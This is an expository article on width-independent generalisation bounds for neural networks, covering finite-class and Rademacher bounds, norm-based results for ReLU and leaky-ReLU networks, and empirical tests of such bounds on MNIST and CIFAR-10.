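# Width-independent generalisation bounds for nearly linear, partly trained neural networks

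## What a generalisation bound says and when it says nothing

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of labelled examples, the training set. But people who use the network care about how often it errs on examples outside that set. A generalisation bound is a theorem that guarantees that the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by no more than a stated amount.

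For neural networks, most of these theorems are true but useless, because the stated amount is so large that a coin toss would satisfy the guarantee. Classical bounds grow with the number of weights, and a modern network often has more weights than training examples. One line of research replaces the number of weights with a measure of their magnitude. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (Golikov, 2024) instead compares an almost linear network with an exactly linear one, and obtains a bound that does not grow with the network's width and can be computed before training. The simplest bound provides a point of comparison for judging this result.

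### Training error, true error and the gap

The task throughout is classification into two classes. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels, and its label y is +1 or −1. The pairs (x, y) come from an unknown probability distribution. The network f turns x into a single score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The error on the distribution, R(f), is the probability that f misclassifies a fresh pair. The training error, R̂(f), is the share of the m training examples that f misclassifies. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). Because the distribution is unknown, we can compute R̂(f) but not R(f). Adding an upper bound on the gap to R̂(f) gives an upper bound on R(f).

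Besides the input dimension d and the sample size m, the sizes that matter are the width n (the number of units in each hidden layer) and the depth L (the number of layers of weights).

The bounds discussed here assume that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution and that new examples come from the same distribution. They therefore don't cover a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, an example from Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

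### The bound for a finite class

Take a single function f and fix it before drawing any data. On each training example f is either wrong, which counts as 1, or right, which counts as 0. The average of these m numbers is R̂(f), and its expected value is R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits how far the average can stray: the probability that R̂(f) falls short of R(f) by a or more is at most e^(−2ma²). Set this probability equal to some small δ and solve for a. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

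R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For m = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The probability is over the draw of the sample. R(f) is a fixed number, as Seldin stresses, but the training error varies with the sample, and it understates R(f) by more than this amount in at most one draw out of a hundred.

A trained network does not meet the condition, since the algorithm chose it by looking at the sample. Seldin illustrates the problem with an informal example. Suppose a university has 2m students, and a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample holds m students, and the learner may pick any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, so some assignment fits the sample perfectly. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and the learner can only guess for them,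 so the expected error is at least 1/4 while the training error is zero.

The remedy is to make the guarantee cover every function that the algorithm might return. Suppose there are M of them, on a list that one could write down before seeing the data. Allow each function a failure probability of δ/M. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any function on the list breaks its limit is at most M · δ/M = δ. Putting δ/M in place of δ in the formula above gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M functions at once,

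R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The bound depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm. A list a million times longer adds 13.8 to the numerator, so the method can handle very long lists. In the birthday example, M is 2^(2m), and the formula gives a bound of at least 0.83 on the gap. This bound is correct but much looser than the 1/4 that the argument establishes.

### A small network on small images

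Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a neural network has finitely many possible settings and the finite-class bound applies to it. Golikov runs experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The images are shrunk to 7×7 pixels, and the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The network has width 64 and two layers of weights, with 49 × 64 = 3,136 weights in the first layer and 64 in the second, for a total of 3,200.

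At 32 bits per weight there are at most 2^(3,200 × 32) = 2^102,400 different networks. The logarithm of that number is about 70,980. With m = 60,000 the bound on the gap comes to

√( 70,980 / 120,000 ) ≈ 0.77,

and the term in δ is too small to show. Even if the network makes no mistake on the training set, the theorem guarantees only an error below 77% on new images, where a coin toss gets 50%.

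This two-layer network has (d + 1)n weights, so the bound grows as the square root of the width. It passes 1/2 at 28 hidden units and 1 at 109, and is about 1.54 at 256. For the 64-unit network, storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 lowers the bound to 0.54, which is still worse than guessing. More data lowers it slowly. The same network needs about 142,000 images to bring the bound down to 1/2, and about 3.5 million to bring it down to 0.1. With 64 units, the full 28×28 images and the usual 60,000 examples, the bound is about 3.0.

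A bound that is no better than a trivial statement is called vacuous, but papers use two different thresholds. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, count a bound as non-vacuous if the error it allows is below 1. Golikov compares the bound with random guessing, which has an error of 1/2 on a balanced two-class task. The value of 0.77 in the example just given passes the first test but fails the stricter second one. Classical bounds can fail even the first test. Dziugaite and Roy note that on full-size MNIST, 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to push these bounds above 1. That layer alone has 56,448 weights, nearly as many as there are training images.

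We can still certify a particular network using held-out data. If we set aside 10,000 images and train on the rest, the single-function bound applies to the images set aside, because the network was fixed before anyone looked at them. With δ = 0.01, the allowance is about 0.015. Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds of around 3% on the test error in roughly this way, on a two-class version of MNIST. Held-out data does not give us a reason why the network generalises, or a forecast of whether it will. Those are the remaining uses for a bound that relies on the training data alone.

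### Uniform bounds and random labels

The finite-class bound is uniform, meaning that it holds for every function in the class simultaneously. It can therefore be no smaller than the gap of the worst function in the class, however unlikely training is to reach that function. This limitation matters because networks can represent functions with very large gaps. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this experimentally, and also showed that ordinary training finds such functions.

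The researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the settings. The networks still fitted the labels, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The figures below are for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

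| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

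A uniform bound whose value depends only on the class of networks and the sample size has to hold for any distribution, including one in which the labels are pure noise. There, the small Inception network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.9, so the bound must be at least about 0.9. Its value is the same for the true labels, where the gap is only about 0.14. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of the work, gives the general test that a measure which is equal on real and randomised labels cannot explain generalisation. Rademacher complexity fails this test almost by definition, because it measures how well a class can fit random signs.

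*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why a uniform bound remains uninformative for large networks even if it counts only the part of the class that training can reach. If that part were small, a uniform bound over it would force the training error on random labels to be high, because the true error is high. The training error was near zero. The paper adds that the theory is still correct. Its theorems guarantee good generalisation when the class is simple, but they don't rule it out for a complex class, which may do well on the particular distributions that occur in practice.

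Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d weights can fit any labelling of m examples. For the 7×7 digits that means 120,049 weights, far more than the 3,200 of the network above. So the proof does not show whether that network could memorise 60,000 random labels, and the network's figure of 0.77 may reflect crude counting as much as real capacity. The random-label argument also does not apply to a training procedure that cannot fit random labels. A linear function of 49 pixels cannot fit 60,000 of them, which is one reason to study nearly linear networks. The argument also does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, which may differ between real and random labels.

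### Margins and the three risks

Bounds of that last kind usually look at the size of the score as well as its sign. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and large when it is right by a wide distance. Fix a threshold γ > 0, the margin. Golikov uses three ways of charging an example for its score:

- Misclassification risk charges 1 if y·f(x) is below 0, and nothing otherwise. Its average is the error already defined.
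- Margin risk charges 1 if y·f(x) is below γ, so that a correct answer with too small a score counts as a mistake.
- Continuous margin risk charges 1 below 0, nothing above γ, and 1 − y·f(x)/γ in between.

With γ = 0.5, an example for which y·f(x) = 0.1 costs 0, 1 and 0.8 respectively. The continuous version always lies between the other two. Write R and R̂ for the misclassification risk on the distribution and on the training set, add a subscript γ for the margin risk and a superscript C for the continuous one. It follows that

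R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + [ R^C_γ(f) − R̂^C_γ(f) ].

It is therefore enough to bound the gap of the continuous risk, which is easier to work with. The misclassification risk jumps when a score crosses zero, but the continuous risk changes by at most a/γ when the score changes by a, so two functions with similar scores have similar risks. The loss on each example also stays between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies and the finite-class bound holds unchanged. A smaller γ keeps R̂_γ closer to the ordinary training error but makes the continuous risk more sensitive to differences in scores.

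### Norms and the leaky ReLU

A margin means little on its own, because multiplying the last layer of a network by ten multiplies every score by ten without changing any prediction. Bounds therefore compare the margin with the size of the weights, using two measures of the size of a matrix W. The spectral norm, ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The identity matrix on 49 coordinates has spectral norm 1, because it leaves every vector unchanged, and Frobenius norm 7. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm, and the two are equal when W has rank one, that is, when all its rows are multiples of a single row.

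Between its layers a network applies an activation function to each unit's value. The one that matters here is the leaky ReLU with nonlinearity ε, for ε between 0 and 1:

φ(z) = z − ε·min(0, z).

The activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. At ε = 1 negative values become zero, which gives the widely used ReLU. At ε = 0.01 the value −2 becomes −1.98. Software libraries usually quote the slope 1 − ε, so a "negative slope of 0.99" means ε = 0.01. At ε = 0 the activation changes nothing and the network is linear, with score W₂W₁x in the two-layer case. This two-layer network is linear in its input but not in its weights, since doubling all the weights quadruples the score.

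### Before or after training

Bounds also differ in when one can compute them. A bound on the gap is a priori if it can be computed before training and a posteriori if it needs the trained weights. The 0.77 above is a priori, because it needed only the sizes of the network and the sample, the number of bits and δ. An a priori bound may also use statistics of the training set. The term applies only to the bound on the gap, so a guarantee that includes an a priori bound may still depend on training. Golikov's guarantee, for example, is the margin risk on the training set plus an a priori bound on the gap, and one has to train the network to compute that risk.

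## How norm-based bounds remove the width of a ReLU network

The finite-class bound depends on the number of weights, so it grows with the width n. Norm-based bounds depend instead on the norms of the weight matrices. If we cap the Frobenius norm of every layer of a ReLU network, the width no longer appears in the bound. The derivation starts from a measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

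### Rademacher complexity

Toss a fair coin for each training input x₁, …, x_m to get a sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1. Then search a class F for the function whose scores agree best with these signs. The Rademacher complexity of F is the quality of the best match, averaged over the coin tosses:

Rad(F) = E max over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ),

where E stands for the average over the signs. If F contains a single function, its complexity is 0, because the plus and minus signs cancel on average. If F can produce every pattern of scores +1 and −1 on the sample, its complexity is 1.

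We can show why this quantity limits the generalisation gap by introducing a second sample of m fresh examples. The risk on the distribution is the expected loss on the second sample, so the gap is an expected difference between the losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the i-th difference but does not change the probabilities, because all examples come from the same distribution. We can therefore put a random sign in front of each difference. Each sample then contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives a factor of 2.

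Using the continuous margin risk as the loss adds a factor 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all functions in F at once satisfy

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + (2/γ)·Rad(F) + a term of order √( ln(1/δ) / m ).

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses a version of this inequality that holds for any number of classes. With its constants, the last term is about 0.02 for m = 60,000 and δ = 0.01. The remaining step is to bound Rad(F) for the function class in question.

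### Linear predictors

Let F consist of the functions w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most M, and let every input have length at most B. The sum Σᵢ sᵢ (w·xᵢ) equals w·(Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ). This product is largest when w has length M and points in the direction of Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ, so its maximum is M times the length of Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ.

That length is the distance covered by a random walk: m steps, each of length at most B, each forwards or backwards at random. The average squared distance is the sum of all products sᵢsⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), averaged over the signs. For i ≠ j the product sᵢsⱼ averages to zero, so only the squared lengths of the inputs survive, and they add up to at most mB². The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, hence at most B√m. Dividing by m gives

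Rad(F) ≤ MB/√m.

The input dimension d does not appear in the bound. A linear predictor on a million pixels has the same bound as one on 49 pixels, provided that the weight vector and the inputs have no larger norms. Halving the bound requires four times as much data.

### Peeling off a layer

A network of depth L computes the score

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ( … φ(W₁x) … )),

where φ acts on each unit separately. Let the Frobenius norm of the j-th layer be at most M_j. The score is a single number, so W_L is a single row. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of this class by removing one layer at a time. The steps below follow the presentation by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*.

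The last layer is a linear predictor applied to the output of the hidden layers, so the argument of the previous paragraphs removes it at a cost of M_L. What is left is the length of the vector

Σᵢ sᵢ φ(W h(xᵢ)),

where W is the last hidden layer and h(xᵢ) is whatever the layers below it produce.

This vector has n coordinates, one for each hidden unit, and here the width could enter. It does not, because the ReLU is positively homogeneous: φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every c ≥ 0. Write the j-th row of W as its length ‖wⱼ‖ times a vector uⱼ of length 1. Homogeneity lets us pull the length out of the activation, and the squared length of the whole vector becomes

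Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² · ( Σᵢ sᵢ φ(uⱼ·h(xᵢ)) )².

The numbers ‖wⱼ‖² add up to the squared Frobenius norm of W, which is at most M²_{L−1}. Each unit contributes its bracket multiplied by ‖wⱼ‖², so the total is largest when the unit with the largest bracket has all of the squared norm and the other units have none. For any given signs, then, the best network in the class needs only one active unit in this layer. Adding more units does not help the class match random signs, so n drops out of the calculation.

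The remaining quantity is M_{L−1} times the absolute value of Σᵢ sᵢ φ(u·h(xᵢ)) for a single unit vector u. We can remove φ using the contraction inequality, a standard result of Ledoux and Talagrand, which shows that applying an activation that never increases distances cannot help a class fit random signs. The proof treats one example at a time, averaging over its two signs. If the maximum is reached at a function g when the sign of example i is +1 and at g′ when it is −1, the example contributes φ(g(xᵢ)) − φ(g′(xᵢ)) to the sum of the two cases. This is at most |g(xᵢ) − g′(xᵢ)|. The rest of the expression does not change when g and g′ trade places, so we can order them to drop the absolute value, which leaves what the example would have contributed without φ.

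The inequality applies to sums without an absolute value, but the previous step produced a sum with one. Since an absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, we can bound its maximum by the sum of the two one-sided maxima. These are equal on average, so the bound introduces a factor of 2. According to Golowich and colleagues, this factor is unavoidable in general.

After these steps the problem has its original form with one layer fewer. Repeating them for all L − 1 hidden layers leads down to the random walk of the inputs:

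Rad(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · M₁M₂⋯M_L · B/√m.

Later papers usually write the first factor as 2^L. The caps M_j must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, but ordinary training does not enforce any caps. Golowich and colleagues note that a union bound over a series of caps, each double the last, extends the guarantee to whatever norms the trained network has, while loosening it slightly.

### Why the Frobenius norm

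Neyshabur and colleagues also determined which norms remove the width from the bound. They take the p-norm of each unit's incoming weights (the sum of p-th powers, to the power 1/p), then the q-norm of the resulting values across units. The bound does not depend on the width whenever 1/p + 1/q is at least 1. The Frobenius norm has p = q = 2, so it just meets this condition.

A construction from the same paper shows why capping the norm fails beyond the boundary. It makes n copies of a hidden unit in a ReLU network and has the next layer average them, which leaves the function unchanged. The copies multiply the Frobenius norm of their layer by √n, while the averaging row has n entries of 1/n and therefore length 1/√n, so the product of the norms is also unchanged. Now suppose we cap only the length of each unit's weight vector, however many units there are. Copying a unit then doesn't increase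 its layer's norm, but the averaging row still gets shorter, so the product falls by a factor of √n for the same function. With enough units, a network of depth 3 or more can realise any labelling of any number of points at an arbitrarily small norm, so this kind of cap gives no generalisation guarantee when the width is unlimited.

Although n does not appear in the formula, the value of the bound still depends on the width in practice through M_j, unless something keeps the Frobenius norms small. For example, an n×n layer drawn at random with entries of variance 1/n, a common scale for initial weights, has a spectral norm that stays near 2 as n grows but a Frobenius norm of about √n.

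### Reducing the cost of depth

The factor 2^(L−1) is suspicious, since for some networks depth cannot matter. Golowich and colleagues consider ReLU networks with one unit per layer. Such a network computes a ReLU of a linear function at any depth, so its complexity should be that of a linear predictor.

Their remedy is to apply the peeling argument inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, the average of a random quantity is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of its exponential:

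m·Rad(F) ≤ (1/λ) ln E exp( λ · max over f of Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ).

Each peeled layer still contributes a factor of 2, but the factors now collect inside the logarithm. Let M = M₁⋯M_L. After L steps the right-hand side is at most

(1/λ) ln( 2^L · E exp(λZ) ), where Z = M·‖Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ‖.

The logarithm turns 2^L into L ln 2. The random walk Z has a mean of at most MB√m, and it rarely strays far from its mean, because flipping one sign moves it by at most 2MB. This adds a term λM²B²m/2. The total is

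(L ln 2)/λ + λM²B²m/2 + MB√m.

A large λ shrinks the first term and a small λ shrinks the second. The best choice balances them, and dividing by m then gives Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

Rad(F) ≤ ( √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 ) · M₁M₂⋯M_L · B/√m.

The exponential factor has become a square root. The table compares the two factors that multiply M₁⋯M_L·B/√m.

| Depth L | Peeling outside the exponential, 2^(L−1) | Peeling inside it, √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 |
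|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.63 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.72 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.27 |

The older argument gives the smaller bound for networks with two layers, and the newer one does for three or more. The newer argument remains the standard tool, and the review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for networks of unlimited width.

Golowich and colleagues can remove the dependence on the depth L entirely. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, then a deep network must have an early layer in which the two norms almost agree. Such a layer is close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number, and the layers above it behave like a function of one variable. Up to logarithms, the resulting bound falls only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much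 data.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, keeps the rate 1/√m and replaces √L with a quantity that is often bounded. Let r_k be the product, over the first k layers, of the cap on the spectral norm divided by the cap on the Frobenius norm, with r₀ = 1. Then

Rad(F) ≤ 15 · M₁M₂⋯M_L · (B/√m) · √( r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{L−1} ).

The proof peels the layers in blocks. After each block, it bounds the score of the partial network by B times the product of the spectral norms, which limits the random fluctuations more tightly than the Frobenius norms do. If the spectral cap is half the Frobenius cap in every layer, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. It grows like L only if nearly all the early layers are close to rank one. However, since r₀ = 1, the factor in front is always at least 15, and the factor of Golowich and colleagues does not reach 15 until a network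 has 142 layers. Sellke's result improves how the bound scales, but the older formula gives a smaller number for networks of ordinary depth.

All these bounds still contain the product M₁⋯M_L. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, this product is 2^L, so the bounds again grow exponentially with depth.

### Spectral norms cannot do the same

The spectral norm is often much smaller than the Frobenius norm, so a bound with spectral norms in place of the M_j would be attractive. Bartlett and colleagues come part of the way. Up to constants and logarithms of m and n, they bound the gap by

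(B / γ√m) · ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ · ( Σⱼ ( ‖Wⱼ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wⱼ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W. They do not peel. They count how many networks it takes to approximate every network in the class, which brings the problem close to the finite-class bound. The method has the advantage that one may subtract a fixed reference matrix, such as the initial weights, from each Wⱼ before summing the lengths of its rows. When Bartlett and colleagues divided the margins of a trained AlexNet by this complexity measure, the values were visibly smaller for random labels on CIFAR-10 than for the true ones, so the measure does react to the difference that purely size-based bounds miss.

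The width appears explicitly only in a logarithm here, but the row sum can also grow with it. The identity matrix on 64 coordinates, for example, has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 8 and row sum 64. Golowich and colleagues point out that each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the last factor is at least L^(3/2).

For the ReLU, no analysis can get rid of such a correction in general. Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows with the width, but for networks of more than one layer it relies on an activation that takes the maximum over all units. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, settled the case of activations that act on each unit separately. They consider two-layer networks with ‖W₁‖ ≤ S₁ and ‖W₂‖ ≤ S₂, and ask how many points the class can shatter with margin a. This means that for every way of dividing the points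 into two groups, some network in the class scores one group at least a above a fixed threshold and the other at least a below it. The number of training examples that a learner needs in the worst case is at least of this order. For the leaky ReLU the theorem gives

c · ε² · (S₁S₂B)² · n / a²

points, where c is a fixed constant. If the norms and the margin stay the same, doubling the width doubles the number of points.

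The construction is easier to follow if we split the activation into two parts:

φ(z) = (1 − ε/2)·z + (ε/2)·|z|.

Suppose the inputs are orthogonal and fall into two groups. Each input in the first group sends a small signal, +z or −z with random sign, to every hidden unit, and inputs in the second group send nothing. All the units have the same output weight. About half of the signals are negative, so the linear part of φ nearly cancels when the units are summed. The absolute values all have the same sign and add up, so the first group's score grows with the number of units.

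The spectral norm barely reflects this arrangement. An n×n matrix with random entries of ±1/√n has a spectral norm near 2 at any width, but replacing each entry with its absolute value makes that norm √n. The Frobenius norm is √n for both matrices, so a cap on it does reflect the arrangement.

The theorem's lower bound applies only if ε·S₁S₂B exceeds the margin a by a constant factor, which requires large weights when the activation is nearly linear. It also requires a high input dimension, since the inputs are at right angles to each other. The low input dimension is decisive for the two-layer network on 7×7 images. A matrix with n rows and d columns has a Frobenius norm of at most √min(n, d) times its spectral norm, and for d = 49 this factor is 7 at any width above 48. A spectral cap on the first layer therefore gives a width-independent bound for this network, with an extra factor of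 √d. In deeper networks the hidden layers are n×n matrices, and the factor can be as large as √n for each of them.

### The linear network

A linear network with one output avoids the difficulty. Without activations, the layers multiply out to a single row vector, w = W_L⋯W₁. The row W_L has length ‖W_L‖, and each further matrix can lengthen it by at most its spectral norm. The network is thus a linear predictor whose weight vector has length at most ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖. If S_j is a cap on the spectral norm of the j-th layer, the result for linear predictors gives

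Rad(F) ≤ S₁S₂⋯S_L · B/√m.

This bound contains no width, no Frobenius norm and no separate factor for the depth. The network may have millions of weights, but they only determine d numbers, and many different choices of weights give the same d numbers.

Suppose a network has 49 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The first layer preserves all lengths, so its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is 7. The second layer is the identity, with spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 8, and the output row has length 1. If the norms are capped at exactly these values, the bound for the linear network is B/√m. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues, which also covers the linear case, gives a bound 3.04 × 7 × 8 ≈ 170 times as large.

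### What the derivation ignores about the activation

The peeling argument uses three facts about φ: it is zero at zero, it is positively homogeneous, and its Lipschitz constant, the largest slope between any two points, is at most 1. The leaky ReLU is homogeneous and has Lipschitz constant 1 for every ε from 0 to 1, because positive inputs pass through it unchanged. The bounds of Neyshabur, Golowich and Sellke therefore take the same value at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 1. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends on the activation only through its Lipschitz constant, so it does not change with ε either.

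In the example with two hidden layers, the argument for linear networks no longer applies when ε changes from 0 to 0.001, and the best guarantee rises from B/√m to about 170B/√m. With the same weights, the two networks' scores differ by at most 0.002B, so the jump comes from the method of proof.

Even the factor of 2 in the peeling step is all-or-nothing in this way. Neyshabur and colleagues found that, for a related norm, it disappears if the activation satisfies φ(−z) = −φ(z), because flipping the sign of a unit's weights can then replace taking an absolute value. The leaky ReLU has this property only when ε = 0.

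Some bounds account for the shape of the activation through its smoothness. Vardi and colleagues show that spectral norms suffice for a two-layer network if φ has a power series a₁z + a₂z² + … that converges fast enough. The bound is then S₂·φ̃(S₁B)/√m, where φ̃ is the same series with every coefficient made positive. For the identity function, φ̃(z) = z, which gives the linear result. A function with a kink at zero has no such series, so the bound does not apply to the leaky ReLU for any ε above 0. Smoothing the kink helps only if the bend is gradual. For one smoothed version of the ReLU, where a parameter r controls the sharpness of the bend, Vardi and colleagues' formula for φ̃(1) gives about 2 at r = 1 and about 13,700 at r = 3.

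Smoothness also helps when we bound how far the weights move during training. Random initial weights have a large Frobenius norm in a wide network, but training may change them only a little, so a cap on the Frobenius norm of W₁ − W₁(0), where W₁(0) is the initial first layer, can be much smaller than a cap on the norm of W₁ itself. The peeling argument does not carry over, because the units of the initial network are all active at once and their combined norm is no longer capped at a small value. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, nevertheless prove such a bound for two-layer networks, independent of both n and d. It needs only the spectral norm of the initial weights, but it requires a smooth activation φ whose slope changes at a rate of at most μ, and μ appears in the bound.

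They also show that the Lipschitz constant alone guarantees little. Suppose we replace the activation and the output layer together with an arbitrary function that has Lipschitz constant 1 and may mix the hidden units in any way. If the initial weights are zero, a width-independent guarantee still exists, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially in the square of the norm cap divided by the accuracy. If the initial weights are non-zero, even very small, no width-independent guarantee exists. The polynomial bounds are possible because the activation acts on each unit separately.

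The bound improves somewhat for a nearly linear activation through the constant μ. If a smoothed leaky ReLU changes its slope from 1 − ε to 1 evenly over an interval of length h, then μ = ε/h, which falls as ε falls. The slope of the leaky ReLU itself jumps at zero, so no finite μ exists and the theorem does not apply. Magen and Shamir leave open whether smoothness is necessary, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calls the smoothness assumption in earlier work critical.

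## What norm-based bounds give when computed on trained networks

The formulas in the previous section contain norms rather than the width, and evaluating them requires measuring those norms on a trained network. The measured norms depend on the width, the sample size and the training time. Even so, a recent bound for two-layer networks stays below 1 at very large widths on easy tasks.

### How the width returns

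If every weight is initialised at random with mean 0 and variance 1/n, each hidden layer has a Frobenius norm of about √n before training. The first layer has nd weights and a Frobenius norm of about √d, and the output row has length about 1. The product M₁⋯M_L is then about √d · n^((L−2)/2), which grows with the width when the network has three or more layers.

The table shows how the theorem of Golowich and colleagues bounds the gap of such a network. The figures are for 49 inputs, 60,000 examples, input vectors of length at most 1 and a margin of 1, and leave out the small term in δ.

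| Width n | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 106 |
| 256 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 850 |
| 1,024 | 0.15 | 5.6 | 6,800 |

The weights of an untrained network do not depend on the sample, so the bound for a single function applies to it. With δ = 0.01 that bound is 0.006 at every width and depth. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the gap of an untrained network is of order 1/√m whatever its width, while the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows at least as fast as n^(L−2), up to logarithms. A norm that measures the weights from zero is therefore unlikely to explain why wide networks generalise. The paper proposes measuring how far the weights move from their random starting point, a distance that shrinks slightly as the width grows.

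### The path-norm during training

A product of layer norms has another defect. If we multiply the incoming weights of one hidden unit by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, a ReLU or leaky-ReLU network still computes the same function, but the norms of both layers change. The path-norm does not have this problem. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. For each path, multiply the absolute values of the weights along it, then add up the products. In a two-layer network with first-layer weights wⱼᵢ and output weights vⱼ, the path-norm is

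P = Σⱼ |vⱼ| Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ|.

The factor of ten cancels on every path. The path-norm can also be far smaller than a product of layer norms. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, while another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. The network always outputs zero and its path-norm is 0, but the product of the layers' largest row sums is a million.

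Neyshabur and colleagues used a peeling argument to prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most 2^L · P · √(ln(2d)/m) times the largest absolute value of any input coordinate, where P is the path-norm. Dziugaite and Roy computed this bound while training a two-layer ReLU network with 600 hidden units on a two-class version of MNIST with 55,000 full-size images. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the complexity term is about 0.093·P/γ, where γ is the margin, so the path-norm must stay below about 11 times the margin for the bound to be below 1.

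The path-norm already exceeds this limit at the usual random initialisation, where a standard deviation of 0.04 per weight gives a path-norm of several hundred. To have something to observe, Dziugaite and Roy therefore reduced the standard deviation to 0.0001, which makes the initial path-norm smaller than 0.01. They also chose the best margin after the fact without correcting the bound for this choice, so the reported bound is slightly too favourable.

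Even so, the bound passed 1 within a fraction of the first epoch, when the training error had hardly dropped below the 50% of random guessing. The margins grew during training, but the path-norm grew much faster. Dziugaite and Roy then added a penalty on the path-norm to the training objective. Only a very strong penalty kept the bound below 1, and in those runs the training error settled at around 20% or 30%, depending on the strength. The bound was still above 1/2, so it guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. Penalties on the absolute or squared weights gave similar results in a brief check.

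### Bounds that grow with the sample

A bound that is too large by a constant factor could still correctly describe how the error changes with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* and found that bounds can fail to do this too. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each image. They stopped training once the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

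The test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the sample size. Over the same range, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. Both quantities appear in the numerators of the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and of a related 2018 bound by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. The factor 1/√m in both formulas shrinks too slowly to offset this growth, so the bounds grew as m^0.68.

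The result depends on how the network is trained. The table shows the effect of sixteen times as much data at some of the measured rates.

| Network and batch size | Bounds multiplied by | Test error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batches of 1 | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batches of 32 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.83 | 0.38 |

With batches of 32, the bounds fall as the training set grows, but more slowly than the error. Larger batches make the updates less noisy, and the weights move less. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, changing the batch size moved the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error changed only slightly and in the opposite direction. So the finding that the bounds increase with more data applies to small batches and several layers, while the weaker finding that they fall too slowly also holds for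 a single hidden layer.

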